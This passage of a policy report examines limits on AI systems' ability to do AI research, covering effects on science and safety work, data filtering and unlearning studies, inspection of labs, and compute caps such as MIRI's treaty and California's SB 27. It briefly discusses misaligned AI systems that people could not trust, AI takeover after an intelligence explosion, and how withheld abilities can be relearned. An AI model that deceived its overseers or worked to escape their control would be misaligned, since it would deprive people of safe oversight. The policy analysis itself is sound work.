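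The two sets of findings are compatible if specialised models do better on well-defined tasks and general models do better on problems that mix several kinds of evidence. But the comparisons are a weak basis for policy. *Science Edge Evaluation* did not separate the effect of specialisation from that of model size or training, and a small specialised model may lose because it is small. None of these studies compared two general models that differed only in AI research ability, which is the comparison a lawmaker would need.

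Bengio and colleagues note that general-purpose AI is already useful in healthcare and scientific research, even though its abilities are uneven. A limit that froze general models at today's level would preserve those uses, but scientists would lose the improvements they could otherwise expect. The HAWK case suggests that a year's improvement can be large.

### When a biologist trains a model

Biologists already ask AI systems to design and train better protein-structure predictors. *AgentFold* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents that tried to improve a small version of ESMFold. One agent proposed a change to the network and wrote the code, another fixed errors until training ran, and a third studied the results. A database stored successes and failures for the agents to use in later proposals, and a search program selected which versions to develop further.

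The agents tried about 80 versions, using roughly 5,000 hours of chip time. The best version raised a score for local accuracy from 0.232 to 0.285. To test the search method, the researchers gave three approaches 36 attempts each. AgentFold's best score was 0.285, compared with 0.265 for independent proposals from OpenAI's Codex agent and 0.260 for a version that chose its next steps at random. Most of the gain was in local detail, and predictions of the proteins' overall shape barely improved.

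This work has a biological purpose and produced a narrow gain, but all of it is AI research. The agents formed hypotheses about network design, wrote training code, ran experiments and interpreted the results, which covers most of the skills that the Sanders–Casar bill would forbid a model to have. ControlAI's rule against AIs improving AIs would also prohibit the project, since agents played the major role in improving a neural network.

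*Agentic AI platforms for autonomous training and rule induction* (2026) describes an even more automated case, in which a general coding agent built five other agents to train models of how proteins interact. These five agents collected and checked the data, converted it into a usable form, designed the model and ran the training.

The problem extends beyond proteins. *Automating ML for Science* tested general coding agents on 20 published scientific benchmarks from 11 fields, including astronomy, chemistry and ecology. Each agent had 12 hours and eight H200 chips to improve on the best published model. At least one agent succeeded on every benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the results by 10.4% on average, and Codex by 4.4%.

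Those gains came almost entirely from ordinary machine learning engineering, such as tuning learning rates, enlarging networks and swapping one standard component for another. For example, Claude raised the accuracy score for finding cones in images of Mars from 16.5 to 30.4 by replacing the original detector with an existing one that suited the task better. If a limit on AI research ability removed these skills, the agents could contribute little on such benchmarks.

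The researchers then gave the agents short written instructions for finding bolder ideas, managing experiments and checking every hour whether they were just adjusting settings. Claude's average improvement rose to 20.1% and Codex's to 8.1%. The instructions mostly made the agents better AI researchers, which improved the scientific results.

Knowledge of the subject also mattered in the most successful case, which was predicting how power flows through an electricity grid. With the instructions, Claude recognised that the error measure followed from Kirchhoff's laws, the basic rules for electrical circuits, so the model could train on it without labelled examples. Claude also used the physical equations to refine the model's predictions. The error fell by 91.0%, compared with 64.4% without the instructions. An AI that was good at physics but weak at machine learning might have suggested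 this approach to a human engineer, who could have done the training.

A rule-maker could classify all of these projects as science based on what they produce, but a method for training protein models may also work on language models, as residual connections from computer vision did. Most of AgentFold's findings concern the geometry of proteins and probably have little value elsewhere. However, a lab could deliberately develop a general optimiser on protein data and then use it on its next frontier model. Whether a method would improve general-purpose models is therefore a better test than which department the researcher works in.

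### Exceptions for science

A ban's effect on applied science depends heavily on its wording. *Article VIII* of MIRI's treaty contains no express exception for applied science. MIRI's later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), permits and encourages research for particular applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, provided that it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities". It also narrows the restriction on training methods to those for general-purpose systems. AgentFold's improvements to a protein predictor would probably qualify for the exception.

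A separate exception covers training runs. Under *Article IV*, two-thirds of the treaty's Executive Council could authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities the Director-General considers safe. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a technical body grants the exceptions, but any council member can veto them. The United States and China would be the first members, so either could block a medical project for reasons unrelated to safety.

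Larger training runs would also have to use techniques from an approved list. A biologist could then train a familiar kind of network but would need a change to the list before training a new kind. AgentFold would avoid this requirement because each version took only about 60 hours of chip time, far below the amount the treaty would monitor, but a project that scaled up its best design might have to comply.

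None of these exceptions would allow a better general assistant. An improved successor to Mythos Preview would advance general capabilities even if its developer sold it only to cryptographers. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement gives up some beneficial AI. They would let people keep using existing models, but warn that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must also control what people use it for. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously that capable. Recent models make that view harder to defend, so inspectors might have to look at what scientists ask their assistants to do.

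*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI by one of the treaty's authors, gives the underlying reason: nuclear power and nuclear weapons are fairly distinct, whereas making AI more powerful also directly makes it more dangerous. This reasoning applies much better to general assistants than to protein predictors.

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a regulator with power over advanced systems could approve a medical model quickly. But approval would not by itself lift the bill's ban on models that can automate AI research. Scientists would need either an exception to that ban or a model that falls below its threshold.

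Under vetted access, the capable model would still exist, but only approved people could use it. This suits a project like the attack on HAWK, where a small team needs a powerful model for a few days. But it is hard to choose whom to approve. A scheme that admitted only recognised lattice experts would have excluded the person who ran the HAWK project. Approval also cannot depend on the applicant's field alone, because a biologist approved to ask for a protein model could ask the same assistant for a better way to train language models. The provider would have to monitor the work as well as check the applicant. Vetted access is also an exception to a limit on ability, because the law must allow somebody to build and hold a model above the limit.

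### Who would bear the cost

A narrow exception would cover finished specialised models but not the use of AI to build new ones. Users of existing protein predictors would lose nothing immediately. Scientists who train their own models would lose the most, especially small groups without machine learning engineers. In the benchmark results, half a day of automated work produced an average improvement of 10% to 20%, which gives a rough idea of the loss. People could achieve much of that improvement by hand, since most of the changes were routine, but they would need more time and money.

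A loose exception would cover anything with a scientific purpose. Frontier labs would benefit most, because they could develop general methods while working on scientific problems, and the public would bear the added risk. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about two years. If a loose exception allowed progress at only a third of that pace, it would still fall tenfold in a little over six years, which is a serious gap in a ban meant to last for decades.

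| Group | Tight exception | Loose exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users of existing specialised models | Little immediate cost | No cost |
| Scientists who train models | Slower work, more hired engineers | Little cost beyond reporting |
| Scientists who rely on general assistants | Access frozen or limited to older models | Access to better assistants |
| Frontier labs | Little room to continue AI research | A possible cover for general methods |
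| The public | Some discoveries come later | A weaker ban |

A tight exception would do less harm in fields where people already struggle to check what AI produces. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running it against a deliberately weakened version of HAWK. But the AES attack requires too much computation to run, and two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. The cryptographer who assessed both results thinks checking is now the bottleneck. A more capable assistant would add little in such fields until it also made its results easier to verify.

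### Safety research is AI research

Safety researchers study how to make AI systems reliable, honest and controllable. They train models, design experiments and look for flaws in existing methods, so a model that is good at this work is almost certainly good at AI research too. For example, Anthropic's Claude agents outperformed two human researchers in studying whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A strict limit on research ability would have prevented this use of automated AI research to make AI safer.

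Limiting AI's ability to do AI research could prolong the ban, because safety researchers would get less help from AI. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their restrictions only after safety researchers have built a track record of solving problems over years. If the remaining work would take people 20 years, AI assistance that doubled the pace would cut this to 10, but it could not shorten the years needed to establish a track record.

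Scher and colleagues consider relying on AI for this research an irresponsible gamble. Early systems might not be capable enough to solve the hardest problems, and making them more capable would increase the danger. They might also be misaligned, in which case people would have to get useful work from systems they could not trust. These are good reasons not to build ever stronger AI researchers in the hope that they will make themselves safe, but weaker reasons to stop using existing models, especially on problems where people can check the answer.

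An exception for safety evaluations is fairly easy to justify, because an evaluator can test a finished model without improving it. A general exception for safety research would be much more dangerous. Training on human feedback developed partly as safety research and is now a standard way to make models more useful. If a lab could build the best possible AI researcher for safety work, it would also have the best one for everything else, and the law would depend on the lab's promise to use it only for safety. If lawmakers want automated safety research, they would do better to approve individual projects, with a fixed amount of compute and outside inspectors who can see what the agents do and which results go into new models.

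## Can AI research ability be held down by withholding data and training tasks?

A developer can comply with a limit on AI research ability only if it knows how to build a model that stays below it. The obvious approach is to keep the model from learning the subject, by filtering machine learning papers and code out of the pre-training data and leaving machine learning tasks out of reinforcement learning. The developer would then try to remove whatever the model learned anyway, which researchers call unlearning. Nobody appears to have published an attempt at this for AI research. The nearest evidence comes from biology, medicine and weapons, where filtering often works well and unlearning mostly doesn't last.

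### What a filter would have to catch

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for text about biological threats. A program first searches each document for words on a blocklist. Over 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these words and go straight into the training data. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then decides which of the remaining documents to drop. Because the model reads so few documents, it adds less than 1% to the training compute.

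A blocklist for AI research might include "backpropagation" and "learning rate". The second stage would have to classify documents such as a statistics textbook with a chapter on gradient descent, a program that speeds up matrix multiplication for a video game, and the many papers like the one on AgentFold, in which biologists train a network to predict protein structures.

A filter can sometimes remove part of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens (words or fragments of words) from training data. For the same loss of medical knowledge, this damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did. A similar filter could keep the protein chemistry in a paper and remove the details of how an AI model was trained.

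Even a perfect filter for AI research text would cover only some of the skills used to build a new model. Text about network designs and training methods can be identified by its vocabulary, but debugging, planning experiments and judging results are part of every science. The filter would also have to check text written by other models, since labs now use a lot of it for training.

### How well filtering has worked

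O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. In the strictest version, they skipped the second filtering stage and dropped every document that the blocklist flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total. The filtered models did no better than chance on a test that required them to assess each possible answer separately, and showed no measurable loss in unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

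Anthropic got a much smaller effect when it filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Its other skills did not decline significantly. The classifier that had done best on artificial test documents did not help on real ones, so a regulator should not approve a filter based on such tests alone.

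Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens out of the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, and it scored near chance on two medical exams. Filtering out whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the compute. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering frontier models.

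Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion parameters. One of the four subjects they removed was code in Lisp, a programming language that is now fairly rare. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to AI research, though not very close. Lisp made up about a quarter of one per cent of the training data in their main experiment, and the models still learned every mainstream programming language.

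Labelling errors could keep these results from carrying over to AI research. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the classifier O'Brien's group built caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If a training set contained a million documents about AI research, an equally accurate filter would miss 20,000 of them and remove about 1.25 million harmless documents.

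Documents that a filter misses may matter more for larger models. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear whether models that learn more from each example need stricter filters. It also cites a study in which filtering did not work on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI.

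Roland and colleagues tested data filtering when half the data had no label. The filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. With the researchers' own method, this fell to 60%. This method directs what a model learns about each subject into a separate module, which the developer can delete afterwards. Once a module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on its subject.

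### Unlearning and fresh models

A developer could apply unlearning to a model that has already been trained. The developer trains the model to do badly on examples of the unwanted subject while preserving its performance on everything else. The effect is usually easy to reverse. Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from small models, then measured how much biology text it took to restore it. An unlearned model needed 13 million tokens, while models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million.

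Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why a model's answers are weak evidence that it has lost an ability. They trained a model that had learned both wanted and unwanted material to imitate one that had never learned the unwanted part. The two models' outputs became almost indistinguishable, but the imitator relearned the unwanted material much faster than the other model learned it. A model with random starting weights, trained to give the same outputs, learned the material about as slowly as the model it copied, so the first imitator's original weights had evidently kept traces of the ability.

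This suggested fixing the problem by unlearning the material and then training a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs. A version that takes less compute only partly resets the weights. Each new weight is (1 − *α*) times the old one plus *α* times scaled random noise, with *α* between 0 and 1. A higher *α* requires more retraining but leaves less of the old ability to recover. At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of a perfectly filtered model with 60% to 80% of the compute, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

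One of their experiments is more relevant here than the work on biology because it removed a skill. The researchers tried to make models forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. With the best unlearning method, accuracy before any retraining was 1.3% on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. Multiplication builds on addition much as AI research builds on programming, so the result is some reason for optimism. But the researchers could sort every problem by its operation, and nobody can sort an AI researcher's skills so neatly. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) lists removing one skill while keeping a closely related one as a problem for future work.

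Newer methods aim to make relearning harder. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) reports that suppressing a subject before release does not stop a model from learning it later, even if the model never knew the material. It proposes blocking the internal pathways that such learning would use. *DETER* (2026) describes suppressing a subject throughout pre-training, which made medical knowledge substantially harder to restore than filtering alone or unlearning did, with limited damage to other abilities.

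| Study | Largest model | What the researchers removed | Immediate effect | Resistance to relearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biological threats | Chance level on one test | Up to 10,000 training steps |
| Chen and colleagues | Undisclosed | Weapons information | A third of the advantage over guessing | Not tested |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Near chance on two exams | 13 times the tokens that an unlearned model needed |
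| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Worse prediction of biology text | About seven times the tokens that an unlearned model needed |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | Gap widened with model size | Better than unlearning |
| Lee and colleagues | 100 million, in the language test | Korean, or multiplication and division | Almost complete suppression | Close to a filtered model |

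### Why AI research may be harder to withhold

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. They don't expect it to work for tendencies such as producing toxic text, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. AI research ability depends on both rare knowledge and common skills. The settings that keep a large training run stable are precise and appear in few documents, but a model can learn to debug from almost any software project.

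Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that filtering can remove whole fields of science or engineering fairly durably, but works less well on niche topics. They leave open whether it can remove a harmful ability, such as attacking computer systems, while keeping a closely related useful one, such as defending them. AI research and ordinary software engineering are at least as hard to separate. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that limiting strong coding ability would conflict with its commercial value.

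Part of the conflict follows from the definition of unlearning. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term, points out that unlearning aims to reproduce the model that would have existed without the data. Any other ability the data helped create should therefore go too. If machine learning papers also taught a model statistics, a developer that kept the model's knowledge of statistics would have hidden some of what the papers taught instead of removing all of it.

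Users can also supply what the developer withheld. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on 1,000 questions that a language model had written from the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A further safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, prevented this until the researchers also fine-tuned the model. An AI research agent can usually search the web, and in PaperBench it gets the paper it has to reproduce. *Why a research ban*, from If Anyone Builds It, advocates a ban on publishing new AI algorithms, but this would not remove the papers that already exist.

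However, anyone with the abstract could have answered those biology questions easily, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could read about an unfamiliar training method and carry it out well. Filtering might therefore still slow an agent down, especially if it had to learn a whole field from its prompt. But testing the model without search would overstate the effect. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests of a model alone can't show that information has been removed from a system with search, memory and other tools.

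A capable model might also work out the missing methods itself. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that models may combine seemingly harmless information for harmful purposes. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight contributes to an error, is an application of ordinary calculus, so an AI system that can prove long-open conjectures could probably derive it. Things people learned by trial and error, such as which network designs keep improving at scale, would be harder to derive because a model would have to run the experiments again.

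*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing a scientific result from a model, along with everything that implies it, and then asking the model to derive the result again. Yang wants to find out whether AI can produce new knowledge, but a regulator could use the same test to check whether withholding a training method achieves anything. The filtering experiments can't answer this because their models were far too weak to reinvent much. The experiments therefore probably make filtering look more effective than it would be for frontier models.

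### Withholding practice

The tasks a model is trained on may matter more to its research ability than the papers in its training data. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from post-training. In the MLExpert study, almost three-quarters of the gain in medals came from practice on machine learning tasks, which a developer would have to leave out to hold research ability down.

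How long that difference would last depends on whether practice creates new skill or brings out ability the model already has. Rathi and Radford argue that pre-training creates a model's abilities and that post-training mainly makes them usable. If this is true of AI research, a model that had never practised would still have most of the ability, and a little training would make it usable. If practice creates new skill, restoring it would take good tasks and a lot of compute. The MLExpert result fits either view, because the model was already winning 38% of medals before this training.

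Practice tasks are easier to inspect than text because there are far fewer of them. Surge AI's coding project, for example, used only 1,700. A rule could exclude any task in which an agent trains or alters a neural network, or is rewarded based on how well a trained network performs. This would clearly cover PostTrainBench and OpenAI's training-speed test, but it might not cover writing fast kernels or repairing a data pipeline. Practice at ordinary coding would also still improve AI research ability to some extent.

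The rule would also have to cover records of real work. When Claude helps an Anthropic researcher with training code, the session contains a research problem, an attempt at it and often some evidence of whether the attempt worked. Training on thousands of such sessions could give a lab's next model more realistic practice than artificial tasks could.

Restricting sales of training data and tasks would not achieve much. Labs' contracts with Surge AI and other data sellers are mostly private, so it is hard to tell how much machine learning practice material the labs buy. A lab can also build tasks itself, as the RSI-Dojo project did for post-training, or adapt public tests.

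Withholding tasks would also not prevent gains from the software around a model. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that the start-up Intology reached 44.7% on PostTrainBench with Locus, a program that turns language models into research agents. The best agent in March had scored 23.2%, although better underlying models may explain some of the difference. Locus also beat the human baseline when it used a very large amount of compute.

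### What an inspector could check

Outsiders know very little about how labs filter their data. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study by O'Brien and colleagues, notes that developers who say they filter don't describe their methods, how much they remove or what effect the filtering has. A law could require them to keep records of this and give inspectors access to the data.

An inspector could then check a random sample. Suppose a lab slipped 25,000 machine learning papers into a set of 300 million documents, or one in 12,000. A sample of 36,000 documents would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But an honest lab could easily have almost as many by accident, since a filter that caught 98% of a million AI documents would leave 20,000 behind. To tell the two labs apart, the inspector would need evidence of intent, such as altered filter settings or a folder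 of papers added after the filtering.

Sampling also depends on the lab declaring the data it really used. To let an inspector check this, the lab could save the model's weights at regular intervals. The inspector would pick a stretch of training at random, rerun it on the declared data and see whether it produced the next saved weights. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would already monitor large training runs, so its inspectors could also do this check.

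Testing the finished model would provide separate evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests the demanding standard that restoring a removed ability should be about as hard as creating it in a model that never had it. An inspector could fine-tune a copy of the model on machine learning material and check whether it learned faster than a model whose training data had been verified. This would probably expose a model like Lee's imitator, which gave the right answers but relearned quickly. The test would be expensive for frontier models, because the comparison model would have to be about as capable in other subjects.

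Training done after the inspection would be the hardest to detect. The fine-tuning that O'Brien's filtered models resisted took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours. A lab with 100,000 chips could do that much computing in just over a second, and a thousand times as much in 20 minutes. A frontier model would need more compute for the same number of tokens, but the run would still be easy to hide among thousands of legitimate experiments.

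Most research on relearning considers an outsider who has a copy of the model but little relevant data. O'Brien and colleagues think good data could be the main obstacle for this outsider, since the biology texts and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. A frontier lab already has the papers it filtered out, its own training code and people who understand both. If it had used separate modules, it could keep the one for AI research and switch it back on. Withholding data could therefore limit what outsiders can do with a released model more than what its developer can do in private.

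### What a lab would gain by cheating

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, a forum essay, argues that the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead of its rivals. A lab's gain from cheating would depend on how close it was to full automation. If secret practice made its research 20% faster, the lab would gain about ten weeks of progress in a year. If the practice enabled full automation and an eightfold speed-up, Forethought's median estimate, a year of cheating would produce eight years of progress at the old pace.

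Penalties would have to be large, and detection fairly likely, to outweigh a gain like that. A few people could fine-tune a model in secret, but the lab would benefit only by using the improved model in its research. Many more employees would then see agents solving problems that the declared model could not, so protecting whistleblowers might help an inspector as much as access to the training data.

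## Would limits on computing power work better than limits on research ability?

A regulator enforcing a limit on AI research ability needs tests that developers might cheat on and has to detect secret training runs that may take only minutes. A compute cap avoids much of this, because inspectors count chips and hours instead of judging what a model can do. The cap would probably work better for the first few years. It would then weaken, because better software gets a more capable model out of the same chips, and a cap on training runs doesn't stop anyone from improving the software.

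### Chips are easier to find than skills

Advanced chips come from very few places. MIRI's *Summary* of the latest version of its treaty notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count nearly every new chip.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 1,000 H100s need about a month for a run of 10^24 FLOP. They would cost about $31 million at MIRI's 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16, and would draw more than a megawatt of power. The run would take about 700,000 chip-hours, 20,000 times as many as the 34 that O'Brien's group spent on fine-tuning to try to restore withheld biology knowledge.

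### A cap on each training run

In October 2023, an open letter called for an international AI treaty that would limit the compute used to train any one model. It also called for a procedure to lower the limit as algorithms improved, so its organisers already expected a fixed limit to become less effective.

MIRI's draft treaty contains the most detailed cap. Under *Article IV* of the version on the website for MIRI's book, anyone may carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first notify the authorities, hand over the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal unless the treaty's council approves an exception. The international agency can ask for copies of the model during a supervised run and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities.

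The later version by Scher and colleagues keeps the same numbers but changes the approval process. The earlier draft let a run go ahead if the agency didn't reply within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline. According to MIRI, supervised runs now need approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors.

Both versions set a lower limit for post-training, 10^23 FLOP. Without it, a developer could use another 10^24 FLOP to improve an existing large model. But some gains in AI research ability may require much less than this limit allows. O'Brien's 34 chip-hours come to roughly 5 × 10^19 operations at the speed assumed above, about 1/200 of the amount a developer can use without reporting it. Practice on machine learning tasks takes more than that, but a developer could do a good deal of it below the threshold.

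The caps are strict by current standards. AB 1 and the Sanders–Casar bill start at 10^25 FLOP, and MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models above that level by 2025. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, so their treaty would ban training either model again. They set a low cap because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and they think a cap that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low.

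### Caps on experiments

A limit on the size of each run doesn't restrict how many runs a lab can do. A lab could do 10,000 experiments of just under 10^22 FLOP each, using almost 10^26 FLOP in total, without crossing a threshold. Those experiments could produce a training method that lets the next permitted run produce a much more powerful model.

The later version of MIRI's treaty deals with this by controlling what large groups of chips do. Owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into a monitored facility. Each facility would have to show that its chips weren't running prohibited training or research, or close. For prohibited research, this amounts to a limit of zero on the computing power available for experiments on monitored chips.

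The 16-chip limit does not affect households or most university groups, since MIRI says a cluster of that size is typical of a well-funded university lab. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s need about 18 days for 10^22 FLOP and five years for 10^24. A small hidden cluster is therefore too slow for a large training run today, but it can still run small experiments continuously.

A milder law could give each lab a fixed number of chip-hours for experiments and let researchers decide how to use them. This would require a record of each large computing job's purpose, which is also the main requirement of a cap on a company's share.

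### Caps on a company's share

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose limiting the fraction of an AI company's compute that goes to research that makes AI more capable. In their illustration, a company spends 64% of its compute on this research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on research that doesn't make AI more capable. The rest is used to check for misuse or sits idle. Under a cap of about 20%, the share for customers rises to 51%.

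The cap covers the computing power used to run experiments, produce training data, train better models, and run the AI agents that help with any of this work. A lab that automated its research would therefore have to fit its agents and their experiments into the same budget, so it could not respond to a shortage of experiments by running a million more agents.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to negotiate something more durable.

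California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would put much of this idea into law. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that large developers would have to publish monthly figures on how they divide their compute among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check the figures. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them.

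The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that SB 27 would cap the share of compute companies devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), published a day later, says the office could impose these limits only after certain regulatory findings. Data Governance Signal also says the office would need to make findings and consider less burdensome options. If so, SB 27 would begin as a reporting law, and companies might never face a cap.

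The office could also set a minimum share for work on reducing risk. Mowshowitz thinks the bill could lead to limits on how fast capabilities advance, and even on how far. He endorses SB 27 but would not have done so a year ago, for fear that officials would apply such a law badly or too aggressively.

### The delay before a new model does research

SB 27's waiting period affects how long each round of self-improvement takes. During the wait, a lab can keep using its older models for research. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh reports in *AI* (2026).

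A fixed wait slows a lab's research more when the lab finishes new models more often. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster, and the law requires a lab to wait 90 days before using a new model in its research. If the lab finishes a model every 90 days, its researchers are always one model behind and work at 83% of the speed they would otherwise reach (1/1.2). If it finishes one every 30 days, they are three models behind and work at 58% (1/1.2³).

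This may be why elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, expect a cap to slow research immediately and a delay to have more lasting benefits. They think caps are about as good as delays, or slightly better, but would ideally combine the two. They also consider a freeze, which would bar labs from using any model above a chosen capability level for AI research. A freeze would bring back the problem of measuring capability, which a simple delay avoids.

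### How better software weakens a cap

Suppose the cap on a training run stays at 10^24 FLOP while better algorithms and data make training three times as efficient each year. After three years, a run at the cap would achieve what takes 3³ = 27 times as much compute today, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If strict limits on research cut the yearly gain to 1.3 times, the same run would achieve what takes only 1.3³ ≈ 2.2 times as much compute today, or 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

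Training runs too small to be monitored also produce better models over time. With efficiency tripling each year, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match today's 10^24 run after a little over four years. A developer could then legally build, without telling anyone, a model as capable as the treaty's cap allows now. Hidden clusters would benefit too. A cluster of 16 H100s needs five years for a 10^24 run today, but after three years of such progress it could match the result of that run in just over two months.

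A common central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of three each year, but the evidence is rough. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. Tadepalli's more recent estimate is a factor of 2.5 each year.

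| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Value of the cap after three years | Time until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | Assumed, under strict limits on research | 2.2 times | 17.6 years |
| 1.8 times | Slow end of Ho's range | 5.9 times | 7.8 years |
| 2.5 times | Tadepalli | 16 times | 5.0 years |
| 3 times | Common central estimate | 27 times | 4.2 years |
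| 5.3 times | Fast end of Ho's range | 147 times | 2.8 years |

A cap might hold up better than these figures suggest, because much of the past progress in algorithms depended on training ever larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. It tested the main innovations one at a time in small models and used other studies' estimates for the rest. Together, these innovations explained a gain of less than 100-fold.

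They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute. After accounting for this, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. If labs could no longer train larger models, they would stop getting the gains that come from this growing advantage.

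A 100-fold gain over 11 years is only about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, after three years, developers could do with a fixed amount of computing power what once took 3.5 times as much, rather than 27 times. However, those experiments used far less than 10^24 FLOP, and the study doesn't cover the recent gains from post-training. The rate under the treaty's cap could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 3 times a year, and another invention as important as the transformer could push it higher for a while.

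A limit on AI research ability would not by itself slow efficiency improvements to 1.3 times a year. People did nearly all AI research between 2012 and 2023, the period for which Ho and colleagues measured the eight-month halving time, and they could continue under such a limit. The limit could, however, prevent the rate from rising. If AI doubled the pace of research, efficiency would improve ninefold each year, making the computing power allowed under a cap 729 times as effective after three years. Holding research to its human pace would reduce that figure to 27, and only restricting human research as well could plausibly bring it near 2.2.

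### Would a cap on experiments slow the software too?

Supporters of compute caps can answer that researchers find new algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. A law that limited compute for experiments as well as for large training runs would slow the algorithmic progress that weakens the cap. This is a good reply, but its strength depends on how much researchers can do with fewer experiments.

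Suppose a law cut research compute from 64% of a company's present total to 15%, and then held the amount fixed. Labs would have 23% of their former research compute. Research would slow to 52% of its former pace if the amount of labour stayed the same, according to the rough formula for labour and compute that Kwa cites. Threefold progress each year would become about 1.8-fold, so after three years a training run at the cap would achieve what takes 5.5 times as much compute at the start.

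The estimate from AI researchers who thought they would be only 40% slower with a tenth of the compute implies a smaller effect. The pace of progress would fall to about 73% of its former level, and after three years a training run at the cap would achieve what initially took 11 times as much compute. Both results are much better than a 27-fold increase, but neither comes close to holding constant what a legal run can achieve.

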